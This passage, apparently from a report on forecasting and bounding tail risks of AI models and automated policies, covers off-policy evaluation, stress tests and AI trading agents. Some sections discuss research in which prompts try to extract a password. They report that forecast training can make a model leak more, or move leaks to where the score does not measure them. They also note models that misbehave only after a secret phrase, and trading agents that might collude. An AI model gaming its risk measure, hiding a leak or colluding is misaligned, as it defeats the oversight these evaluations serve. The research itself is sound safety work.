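Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. They forecast the highest score from 44 prompts for eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At the deployment size with the worst forecast for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the true probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest, 5 times for the next smallest and 246 times for the largest.

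These factors describe the worst deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts are fewer than Jones and colleagues used. In another experiment with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum tested the smallest Qwen3 model with larger evaluation sets, each paired with a deployment set ten times as large. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. An assessor therefore can't correct the forecast with a fixed margin, because the error can go in either direction.

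### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so developers can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part. They used the evaluation part to forecast the highest scores in the deployment part, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. They then tested the forecast on new sets of inputs.

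The two main settings are a password game and a gridworld. In the password game, a small language model is told never to reveal a password, and the prompts are designed to extract it. In the gridworld, a simulated agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and the risk score is the reward it loses compared with the best possible route. Both settings include a rare, dangerous kind of input that is usually missing from the evaluation data, so the original forecast tends to be too low.

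| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for evaluation and deployment | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Share of the dangerous kind | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| Cut in squared error, forecast training | 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Cut in squared error, ordinary training to lower risk or raise reward | Less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

In the password game, the average squared error fell by a factor of 44, from 3.08 to 0.070. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before the improvement and 1.8 after it. The figure of 60 is the average of the ratios from ten training attempts, which gives more weight to the most successful ones.

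The gridworld result is weaker evidence for the idea because ordinary training to maximize reward improved the forecast just as much. Forecast training did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum fitted a simple correction to both forecasts, which raised the improvement to 52-fold for forecast training and 26-fold for ordinary training.

The method also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training. A developer with these scores for one use of a model could examine the worst cases for that use directly. The method helps when many similar uses follow and each allows only a small evaluation, such as when each customer has a new password.

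### A forecastable tail can still be dangerous

Training that rewards only accurate forecasts could produce a model that reveals the password to everyone. Such a model's worst case is perfectly forecastable, and raising the evaluation scores is one way to correct a forecast that is too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak on new passwords rose from about 11% to over 50%.

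The main safeguard blocks any part of a training adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's score. With this safeguard, the highest leak probability in the password game fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the worst loss of reward in the gridworld fell to less than a third of its original value.

The rule does not guarantee a safe model. All inputs share the same model, so an adjustment that lowers one score can raise another. The rule also does not ensure that the model stays useful. In the first experiments on toxic prompts, the forecast improved and the measured risk fell almost to zero, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly printed asterisks. Ordinary training to lower the risk had the same effect.

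A gentler version discourages raising scores above their original values and limits how far training can compress the tail. It cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. But in each of the 40 new sets of prompts, at least one prompt became riskier, sometimes by up to tenfold.

Training might also shift risk to where the score does not measure it. The password score covers only the start of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from models with four billion parameters. Before training, 388 of them contained the password, 170 of these only after the start. After training, none did. This is good evidence that training did not simply postpone the leak, but the replies came from only 21 combinations of trained model and password.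 The researchers also searched only for the password itself, so they would have missed a hint or an encoded version.

Forecasts by five methods that weren't used in training also improved, but they all used the same risk score, so they can't show whether the model learned to behave in risky ways that the score misses. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checks with measurements that training never used. An assessor could also keep both the measurement and some kinds of input secret from the developer, since the researchers tested only kinds of input that they had trained on. The assessor should also set a limit on the forecast worst-case risk, however accurate the forecast is.

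### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared extrapolation with importance sampling as ways to estimate how often random text from a given source would make a model choose one particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Because the models were very small, Wu and Hilton could measure these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

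Their importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the output. Their main extrapolation method instead split the model's internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial states that lead to the output. It is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

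Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain sampling. But the search methods often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to other outputs whose true probabilities they knew. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an assessor would not have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment and added a form of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal state. Their method was usually more accurate than the extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. An assessor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

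Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number. Searching for an input that produces a chosen number is hopeless, but the probability that a random input does so is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase. Extrapolating from the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts would also fail, unless those prompts bring it measurably closer to misbehaving.

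Importance sampling is better when the assessor knows how often each input occurs naturally and can find failures and cause them safely. It needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, and the assessor can examine the failures it produces. Extrapolation is better when the assessor has only a sample of real inputs, or when causing many failures would be dangerous, as with an agent that can spend real money. It is most credible when the evaluation set already contains the kinds of input that matter and the deployment is at most a few hundred times as large as that set.

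Jones and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using importance sampling to estimate each query's probability of harm, which would take many repeated attempts to measure directly, and then extrapolating across queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests part of this idea with 7,725 queries. Estimates for 30% of them reliably forecast how harmful the worst query in the rest would be. The remaining 70% was only a little over twice as large as that sample, so this forecast was much easier than one for a deployment of millions of queries.

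## Can past records reveal a new policy's tail?

A firm planning to replace a policy often has years of records showing what the old policy, or an employee, decided and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed in the same situations, without deploying it. Most work on this method concerns average results, but the records also contain some information about the tail.

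### Reweighting the records

Each record consists of a situation, an action and a loss. The assessor gives it an importance weight:

weight = probability that the new policy takes this action here / probability that the old policy took it

This is the same correction as in rare-event simulation. Suppose an old ordering policy chose a small order 90% of the time and a large one 10% of the time, at random, while the new policy chooses each half the time. With invented results for 1,000 records:

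| Action | Records | Losses above 100 euros | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 900 | 9 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Large order | 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The old policy lost more than 100 euros in 13 of 1,000 cases, and the new one would do so in about 25. Repeating the calculation for every threshold t gives the whole distribution of losses:

estimated share of losses above t = sum of the weights of records with a loss above t / number of records

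The assessor can then read off VaR and CVaR as if the new policy had produced the losses.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates the distribution this way and puts a confidence band around it. The worst distribution within the band gives an upper limit on CVaR or any other measure, and all these limits hold at once. In the paper's tests, the limits on CVaR needed more data to become tight than the limits on the median.

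Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, independently developed a similar method for single decisions. If losses lie between 0 and D, they guarantee with 95% confidence that

error in CVaR ≤ (D / α) × largest weight × √(8 × ln 80 / number of records)

For a tail fraction α of 1%, guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of D requires 35 million records even if the two policies are identical, and 88 billion if the largest weight is 50. Typical errors are much smaller than the guaranteed limit, but the number of records needed for the guarantee grows quickly as the tail gets rarer and the largest weight increases. The guarantee does not cover VaR, which can jump when the distribution changes slightly.

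The same paper presents a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of the losses and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. On one dataset it needed about a tenth as many records as weighting alone. On another it did worse with few records, because the model was still poor.

These tests used large tail fractions. Huang and colleagues estimated the average of the worst half of outcomes. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) tests a doubly robust method that chooses between two treatments by CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, using the worst 5% to 40%. Its choices were close to the best possible, but many disasters are far rarer than one in 20.

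### Ten records of an extreme action

Suppose the old policy took an extreme action once in 1,000 decisions and the new one takes it once in 20. Each record of the action then has a weight of 50, and about ten of 10,000 records will show the action. If one in 100 of these actions ends in disaster, the chance that the records contain no such disaster is about 90%.

The new policy would cause a disaster once in 2,000 decisions. If each disaster costs 100,000 euros and nothing else costs anything, the policy's CVaR at 1% is 5,000 euros. The estimate from the records is zero nine times out of ten, but 50,000 euros if they contain one disaster. An assessor would need about 300,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, compared with 6,000 decisions by the new policy itself.

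The effective sample size, a common check on the weights, would not reveal the problem. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and here it is about 2,900, even though only ten records involve the extreme action. Applying the zero-failure bound to those ten records is more informative. Ten trials without a disaster are consistent with a disaster rate of up to 26% per extreme action, so the new policy's overall rate could be as high as 1.3%, or 26 times the true rate.

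### How many records a certificate takes

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, work out how much data an assessor needs to certify that losses exceed a budget in no more than a share α of cases. In the setting they analyse, the number of records grows in proportion to

largest weight × α × ln(K / δ) / margin²

where K is the number of candidate policies, δ the accepted chance of a wrong certificate, and the margin the gap between α and the policy's true share. If the margin is always half of α, a tail ten times rarer takes ten times as many records.

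The test used RouterBench, a collection of 36,481 prompts with the answers and costs of five language models. The policies are routers, which choose the model that answers each prompt. The table shows how many records gave a 90% chance of certifying a router, with 32 candidates and a limit on cost per prompt.

| Permitted share over budget | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 10 | Largest weight 25 |
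|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,600 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 16,700 | 50,300 |

In a separate study of how much text models produce while reasoning, the method certified that a router would exceed its budget in at most 9.7% of cases. On 2,000 new problems, the router exceeded its budget 5.1% of the time. Like VaR, such a certificate bounds how often losses exceed the budget, but not by how much.

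The result also depends on what the firm stored. Some systems keep only the weighted count of acceptable outcomes. An assessor might then estimate the tail by subtracting the weighted share of acceptable outcomes from 100%. In the disaster example, the old policy might by chance have taken the extreme action seven times instead of ten. The weighted share would then be 98.5%, and the estimated disaster rate would be 1.5% even though no disaster occurred. With 13 extreme actions, the share would be 101.5%. On RouterBench, a certificate based on acceptable outcomes needed 26,700 records, while the other needed 1,900. Storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate as well removes this disadvantage.

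Choosing among candidate policies creates another risk, because the one that looks safest may look that way only by chance. When Bourigault and Bourigault ran a simulation without correcting for this choice, about 10% of certificates were wrong instead of the intended 5%. Waiting for more records after an inconclusive result causes a similar problem. Stephan Bongers, of the Dutch research centre CWI, is developing intervals for off-policy evaluation that stay approximately valid no matter when the analyst stops collecting records.

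### Actions the old policy never took

If the old policy never took an action in some situation, no record shows what would have followed, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Off-policy evaluation therefore needs *overlap*, meaning that in each situation the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old policy was a fixed rule, it always took the same action in the same situation, so there is no overlap wherever the new policy differs from it.

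If the new policy takes actions in 20% of cases that the old policy never took in similar cases, the estimate omits those cases and may do so without an error message. The importance weights then average about 0.8, when they should average about 1. Replaying past demand, as Alibaba did, avoids the problem, but a lender cannot replay repayments from someone who never got a loan.

### Weights over a long run

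As in rare-event simulation, the weights of the steps multiply over a run. Suppose a 90-day run contains 13 weekly orders. The old policy chose between two order sizes by tossing a coin, and the new one doesn't choose at random. On average, only one recorded run in 8,192 matches the new policy throughout. A matching run gets a weight of 8,192, and every other run gets a weight of zero. Researchers call this problem the curse of horizon.

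In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended the doubly robust estimate to such sequences. A model predicts the distribution of the remaining losses at each step, and the weights correct its errors. They tested the method on runs of 200 steps, in a game with a dangerous cliff and in a simulator of diabetes treatment. The method estimated the average of the worst quarter of runs more accurately than weighting alone, although the model alone could do better when there were very few records. The old policies in these tests were mixtures of the new policy and random actions, which guarantees overlap.

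The paper also proves that no method can escape the problem in general. Even the best possible method has a worst-case error in CVaR of at least a constant times

(D / α) × √(average squared weight / number of runs)

In the coin example the average squared weight is 8,192, so 8,192 records are worth about as much as one run of the new policy. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports that a neural network can estimate the whole distribution with as many records as conventional methods need for the average alone. This reduces the number of records needed, but it doesn't provide information about disasters that the records don't contain.

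### Unrecorded reasons

The old decisions may also have depended on something that nobody wrote down. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants who look identical on paper. Half make a good impression, and 1% of them would default on a large loan, compared with 9% of the other half. The officer gives large loans to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the records show a default rate of 1.8% on large loans. If a new policy gave everyone a large loan without an interview, 5% would default. More records of the same kind would make the assessor more confident in the 1.8% figure without bringing it closer to 5%.

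Chandak and colleagues point out that automated systems can avoid this problem. Unlike a human officer, a program can log its own probabilities, here 90% and 10%. If the old policy did so, weights based on those probabilities give the correct 5%, even if the new policy lacks information the old one used.

Ignoring the logging probabilities causes errors even when the reasons for past decisions are on record. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) examines methods that predict a range of outcomes for each action using only that action's records, which come mostly from situations that favoured the action. When logging probabilities were as low as one in 1,000, a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only about 42% for the worst-affected action.

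### Staying close to the old policy

A firm can limit these problems by changing the old policy only slightly. If the new policy took the extreme action once in 500 decisions instead of once in 20, the weight would be 2. The same ten clean records would then give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the overall disaster rate, instead of 1.3%. The firm would still know no more about the action's risk, but the bound would be lower because the policy would take that action less often.

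*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) trains policies by assuming the worst possible outcome wherever the old policy never took the proposed action. This favours policies that stay close to the old one. The error bound for the distribution includes the share of records that are uninformative for this reason, and that share does not shrink as data accumulate. To bound CVaR, the assessor has to divide the share by the tail fraction. If 1% of records are uninformative, the bound on CVaR at 1% is no better than the maximum loss, because those cases could make up the entire tail.

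Wan and colleagues conclude that, as records accumulate, the error in learning a policy for CVaR shrinks at the same rate as the error in learning one for the average. But the bound on the error is 1/α times as large, where α is the tail fraction, so when α is 1%, guaranteeing the same error takes 10,000 times as many records.

A firm can also plan ahead by having the old policy try the relevant actions at random more often. Bourigault and Bourigault found that choosing the probabilities of these actions with the tail in mind cut the data needed on RouterBench by a factor of 2.3 to 6. Random trials are reasonable when the worst outcome is an expensive chatbot answer, but not when someone could die.

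### Bounding what the records cannot show

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied a fixed rule without any overlap. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use a points system called the Public Safety Assessment when setting release terms for people awaiting trial. One part adds up points for factors such as a current violent offence or earlier convictions, and flags anyone with four or more as at risk of committing a violent crime. A field experiment randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, and judges saw it in 948 of 1,891 cases. But the experiment did not randomize the flag, so no judge saw an assessment that gave someone four points and no flag.

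The researchers considered every relationship between the flag and the outcomes that was consistent with the data and with stated restrictions on its form. They calculated each possible rule's worst-case performance across these relationships and chose the rule with the best worst case. The existing rule is one of the options, so the method keeps it when the data cannot establish an improvement. This limits the probability of choosing a rule that is worse overall.

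The method found that the system could safely flag fewer people when the cost assigned to a violent crime was fairly low, but it kept the existing rule when that cost was high. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail because the data were too noisy to justify a change. Neither result is evidence that the existing rules are good. The guarantee concerns the average outcome, so severe harm affects the choice only through the cost that someone assigns to it.

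### Extrapolating with stated assumptions

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025) later replaced the worst case with a probability model in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*. They examined an algorithm that the US military used in the Vietnam War to combine 20 scores for each region into a security rating from 1 to 5. Commanders consulted the rating when choosing targets for air strikes, and an earlier study had found the strikes largely counterproductive. The algorithm used fixed tables, so again there was no overlap. The Bayesian model starts from explicit assumptions about how outcomes vary with the scores, and its estimates become less certain further from the data.

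They also wanted to avoid a new policy that does better on average by harming some regions. Their measure, the average conditional risk, is the share of the population in groups that can expect a worse outcome under the new policy than under the old one. They illustrate it with two groups of equal size, where higher numbers are better:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Average | Average conditional risk |
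|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Policy I | 4 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| Policy II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The method maximizes the average result while keeping the expected value of this risk below a limit. Suppose a change would bring one group an estimated gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, and another a gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance of harm is 16% for the first group and under 0.1% for the second. If the groups are equally large and the limit is 5%, the method makes the change only for the second group, although the expected gain is ten times as large for the first. In some simulations with noisy data, the limit also improved the average result.

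The revised algorithm rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to economic and political factors than to military ones. It never went into use, so there are no outcomes to check it against. Like failure probability, the average conditional risk counts a group that loses 2 as much as one that loses 2,000, which is a weakness in a measure of tail risk. A firm can choose to count only groups that lose more than a set amount. But the measure uses each group's expected outcome, so it can still miss a rare disaster within a group.

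When the danger comes from outside events, an assessor can combine weighting with extreme value theory. In *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025) estimate how much a measure such as flood protection would reduce losses in disasters more severe than any on record. They assume that the measure does not affect the event's severity, which is plausible for hurricanes but not for a trading policy that can deepen a crash. They also assume that losses grow as a known power of severity, and the forecast depends heavily on that power. If losses grow with the fourth power and the assessor assumes the third, a forecast for an event ten times as severe as those on record will be ten times too low.

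## What do stress tests add when future conditions are unknown?

To estimate how often a policy will fail, an assessor needs a test distribution or records from similar conditions. Neither exists for a kind of market crash that has never happened. In a stress test, the assessor runs the policy under chosen severe conditions, usually without claiming to know how probable they are. This doesn't give a failure probability, but it shows how the policy behaves in situations that no sample contains.

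### Three ways to stress a hedging policy

Suppose a bank has sold options on a share index and loses money on them when the index moves sharply in either direction. An automated policy hedges this risk once a day. For each 1% that the index has fallen, it sells shares worth 4 million euros, and for each 1% rise it buys the same amount. The policy trades only after the index has moved, so the hedge is always a little behind. Before trading costs,

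loss for one day = 20,000 × (x² − 1) euros

where x is the day's move as a percentage of the starting price. The −1 stands for the 20,000 euros a day that the bank earns from the options. The bank breaks even if the index moves 1% and loses 60,000 euros if it moves 2%. These figures are invented, and real option losses don't follow such a simple formula.

A *sensitivity test* changes one input at a time. If the index moves 8% instead of 1%, the bank loses 1.26 million euros. If trading costs rise from 0.05% to 1% of the amount traded, a 1% move costs the bank an extra 38,000 euros. If the price feed fails and the policy misses a day's trade while the index falls 1% on each of two days, the loss is 20,000 × (2² − 2), or 40,000 euros. The last two results look harmless. ESMA's requirement that trading systems handle twice their peak volume is also a sensitivity test, but it tests only capacity.

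A *scenario test* changes several inputs together, as a real crisis would. Suppose the index falls 8%, the feed fails, the index falls another 7% the next day, and selling shares costs 1% when the policy makes its delayed trade. The loss is 20,000 × (15² − 2), or 4.46 million euros, plus 0.6 million for selling 60 million euros of shares. With a working feed, the same two falls would have cost 2.22 million before trading costs. The feed failure therefore adds more than 2 million euros in this scenario, although it added only 40,000 in the sensitivity test.

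A *reverse stress test* starts from an unacceptable loss and asks what would cause it. For a loss of 5 million euros, the bank might find three causes:

- The index moves 16% in one day.
- The policy cannot trade for five days, and the index falls 3.2% on each of them.
- The feed wrongly reports that the index has halved. The policy sells 200 million euros of shares and buys them back after the correction, at a cost of 1.25% each way.

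The third requires no market move, so a bank that tested only crashes would miss it. The bank can then ask how plausible each cause is and whether it is preventable. A limit of 40 million euros on daily sales would stop most of the damage from a false price, but would also leave the bank partly unhedged if prices really fell by more than 10%.

Adaptive stress testing also works back from a failure, but it needs a probability for each disturbance.

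### Hazard analysis as a source of scenarios

Engineers have a systematic way to look for such causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no component breaks. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst environment. They then go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. For the hedging policy, the four standard questions could lead to these scenarios:

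| When would it be unsafe to … | Scenario for the hedging policy |
|---|---|
| not act? | The feed fails, and the policy does not sell in a falling market |
| act? | The policy sells because of a false price |
| act too early or too late? | The index falls 16% before the daily trade |
| stop too soon or continue too long? | A limit on sales halts the hedge halfway |

The next step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. In an ordinary control system, analysts can trace the logic through separate components, but a neural network has no such components. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments instead. It divides a mission into phases and tests the trained policy separately in each one while increasing sensor noise, delays, wind or other disturbances. It then uses the failures to limit where the policy may operate and to change its training, and repeats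 the analysis.

The example is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest and has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The table shows how often it got past a single tree.

| Wind (metres per second) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

Without wind, a cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90%. The drone often reacted too weakly to obstacles, and in wind it sometimes reacted too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s.

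The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Senczyszyn and colleagues show flight paths from sets of 20 runs. If the 95% also comes from 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Even in still air, where all 20 runs succeeded, the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which they list as a hazard. The tests are much better evidence that the policy cannot cope with strong wind. They added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but have not yet published the results.

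### Conditional value at risk as a worst case

The CVaR at a tail fraction α is also the result of a kind of scenario test, because it equals the highest average loss under any distribution that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α.

The list of 20 ordering runs shows why. Each run has a probability of 5%, and at a tail fraction of 10% the factor is 10, so a scenario can raise the probability of any run to at most 50%. The worst scenario gives 50% each to the two most expensive runs, which cost 400 and 64 euros, so the average is 232 euros, which is the CVaR. For policy B at a tail fraction of 1%, the worst scenario makes the loss of 1,000 euros 100 times as frequent, so that it occurs in one decision in 100, and the average loss is 8.9 euros.

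Suppose the Christmas rush makes up 2% of an ordering policy's test runs. If every future week were a rush week, those runs would be 50 times as frequent. The average loss in that future would be no higher than the CVaR at 2%, so an assessor who knows the CVaR has an upper limit on that loss without simulating the future separately. The limit doesn't cover outcomes that were impossible under the original distribution.

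### How large a shift would push the loss too high?

To use CVaR this way, the assessor has to decide how much conditions might change. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, consider this one of the biggest difficulties with tail measures, because people have little sense of what a plausible shift is. They find it easier to state how large a loss they could tolerate. The proposed stability measure therefore works like a reverse stress test. The assessor chooses a threshold y for the average loss, and the measure is the size of the smallest shift that would reach it:

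stability = the minimum of D(Q, P) over all distributions Q whose average loss is at least y

Here P is the test distribution and D is the relative entropy:

D(Q, P) = average under Q of log(probability under Q / probability under P)

Higher stability is better, because conditions would have to change more before the average became unacceptable. Relative entropy also measures how easily an observer could notice the change. If D is 0.05, each new run adds 0.05 on average to the logarithm of the odds that conditions have changed from P to Q. An observer who starts with even odds needs about 60 runs to reach odds of 20 to 1.

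The assessor doesn't have to search through all possible distributions, because a classical result turns the problem into a search for a single number λ:

stability = the maximum over λ of [ λy − log(average of exp(λL)) ]

If the loss L is normally distributed, the logarithm equals λ × mean + λ² × variance / 2. The expression in brackets is then highest at λ = (y − mean) / variance, which gives

stability = (y − mean)² / (2 × variance)

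The worst shift in this case moves the whole bell curve until its mean reaches the threshold y. Suppose one ordering rule loses 40 euros on average with a standard deviation of 20, and another loses 42 with a standard deviation of 10. For a threshold of 60 euros, the first rule has a stability of 400 / 800 = 0.5 and the second has 324 / 200 = 1.62. The second rule has a slightly worse average but would withstand a much larger shift.

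Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on models that predict whether a low-income American has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. They trained three models on survey data as an analyst might have in 2015, then tested them on data from later years, through 2018. They set the threshold at an error rate of 44%, and the measure covered changes in only ten characteristics, such as employment and years of education.

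| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (a sequence of decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest (trees trained separately) | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

The LightGBM model had the lowest error in 2015, but its performance dropped substantially in later years, while logistic regression and the random forest stayed steady. LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits people received from health professionals, which changed over time. The measure had correctly ranked LightGBM as the least stable. But it had also rated logistic regression far more stable than the random forest, whose score was much closer to LightGBM's, and those two models did about equally well in later years. The size of a gap between scores is therefore not a reliable guide to how much later performance will differ.

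A second experiment compared policies that decide which waiting job to serve next. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had an average cost of 1,869. A simple rule, which favours jobs that are quick to serve and whose cost of waiting is rising fast, had an average cost of 1,904. The simple rule was slightly more stable, with a score of 0.236 against 0.225. It also held up better when Namkoong and colleagues simulated five specific changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals.

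Like CVaR, the measure can only reweight outcomes that are already possible, and an estimate from a test can only reweight the outcomes seen in that test. If policy B gains 1.10 euros on each of 1,000 test decisions, no reweighting turns the average into a loss, so the estimated stability against losing money is infinite. The true value is about 0.0016, because B loses money on average once its large loss becomes 11 times as frequent.

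The estimate is difficult even without such a hidden loss. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the error shrinks more slowly as runs are added when the threshold is high. For one class of losses with roughly exponential tails, halving the error can take about 16 times as many runs, instead of the usual four, if the threshold is four times the average loss.

### When a policy changes its own conditions

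In the hedging example, the index falls by the same amount whatever the policy does. Real selling pushes prices down. Suppose selling 40 million euros of shares lowers the index by 1%. After a 5% fall, the policy sells 20 million euros, which lowers the index by another 0.5%. It then sells 2 million more, and so on. If N banks run identical policies,

total fall = 5% / (1 − 0.1 × N)

| Banks with the same policy | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
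|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fall after a 5% shock | 5.6% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

With ten or more banks, the rounds of selling never get smaller, and prices stop falling only when other investors decide to buy. A bank that replayed recorded prices would see a fall of 5%, and one that simulated the effect of its own trades would see a fall of 5.6%. Neither test would reveal the danger, because that depends on how many other banks have similar policies.

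Something like this happened in October 1987, when many American institutions followed programs that sold share futures as prices fell. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day, and a presidential task force named this selling as one of the causes, although economists still disagree about how much it contributed.

People can also change their behaviour in response to a policy. Customers may learn which wording gets an agent to pay a refund, and a rival trader who recognises a hedging pattern can sell just before the policy does. Test customers and recorded prices do not adapt like this unless the assessor builds these reactions into the test.

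Agents built on the same model can also fail together without influencing each other. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of losing 1,000 euros in a given month. If the failures are independent, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months is about 19 euros. Suppose instead that half of that risk comes from a fault in a shared model that makes all the agents fail at once. The average loss over all months barely changes, but the average in the worst 1% of months rises to just over 500 euros per agent, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

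Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop a theory of this effect in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk, so firms and supervisors have to limit reliance on any single model beforehand. That conclusion depends partly on their assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to real data for future work.

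### Concern and evidence about herding

Herding is when many investors react to events in the same way at the same time. The Bank of England has spent much of 2026 studying whether AI agents might herd. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It told the committee that it was running scenario analyses and simulations with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

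Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warns in the speech *Agents of change* that agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could make prices swing more in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. Breeden mentions earlier exercises in which financial firms responded to a crisis over several rounds as they learned what the others had done. These exercises address the weakness of the single-bank test because each firm's reaction becomes part of the next round's conditions. Breeden also raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

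The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios under controlled conditions, with rule-based managers for comparison. The partners want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June, and its description contains no results.

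Officials distinguish between present and future risk. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall proposed searching for inputs that make trading agents misbehave. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

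The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, of which Hall is a member, published its own assessment that month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises the committee's worry that agents could move deposits and investments fast enough to leave banks and regulators less time to respond. In the extreme case, this would be a faster bank run. It could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted, so a firm would not find the problem by testing its own agent for errors.

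The committee still thinks firms make limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents that can act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't measure how much money the agents control. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

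Published experiments provide little support for a specific forecast. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to create price bubbles. Unlike people, the models mostly traded close to the asset's true value, which is reassuring. But their strategies also varied less than people's, which is a condition for herding. Because the asset's value was known, the experiment is weak evidence about how models would trade in a crisis when asset values are unknown.

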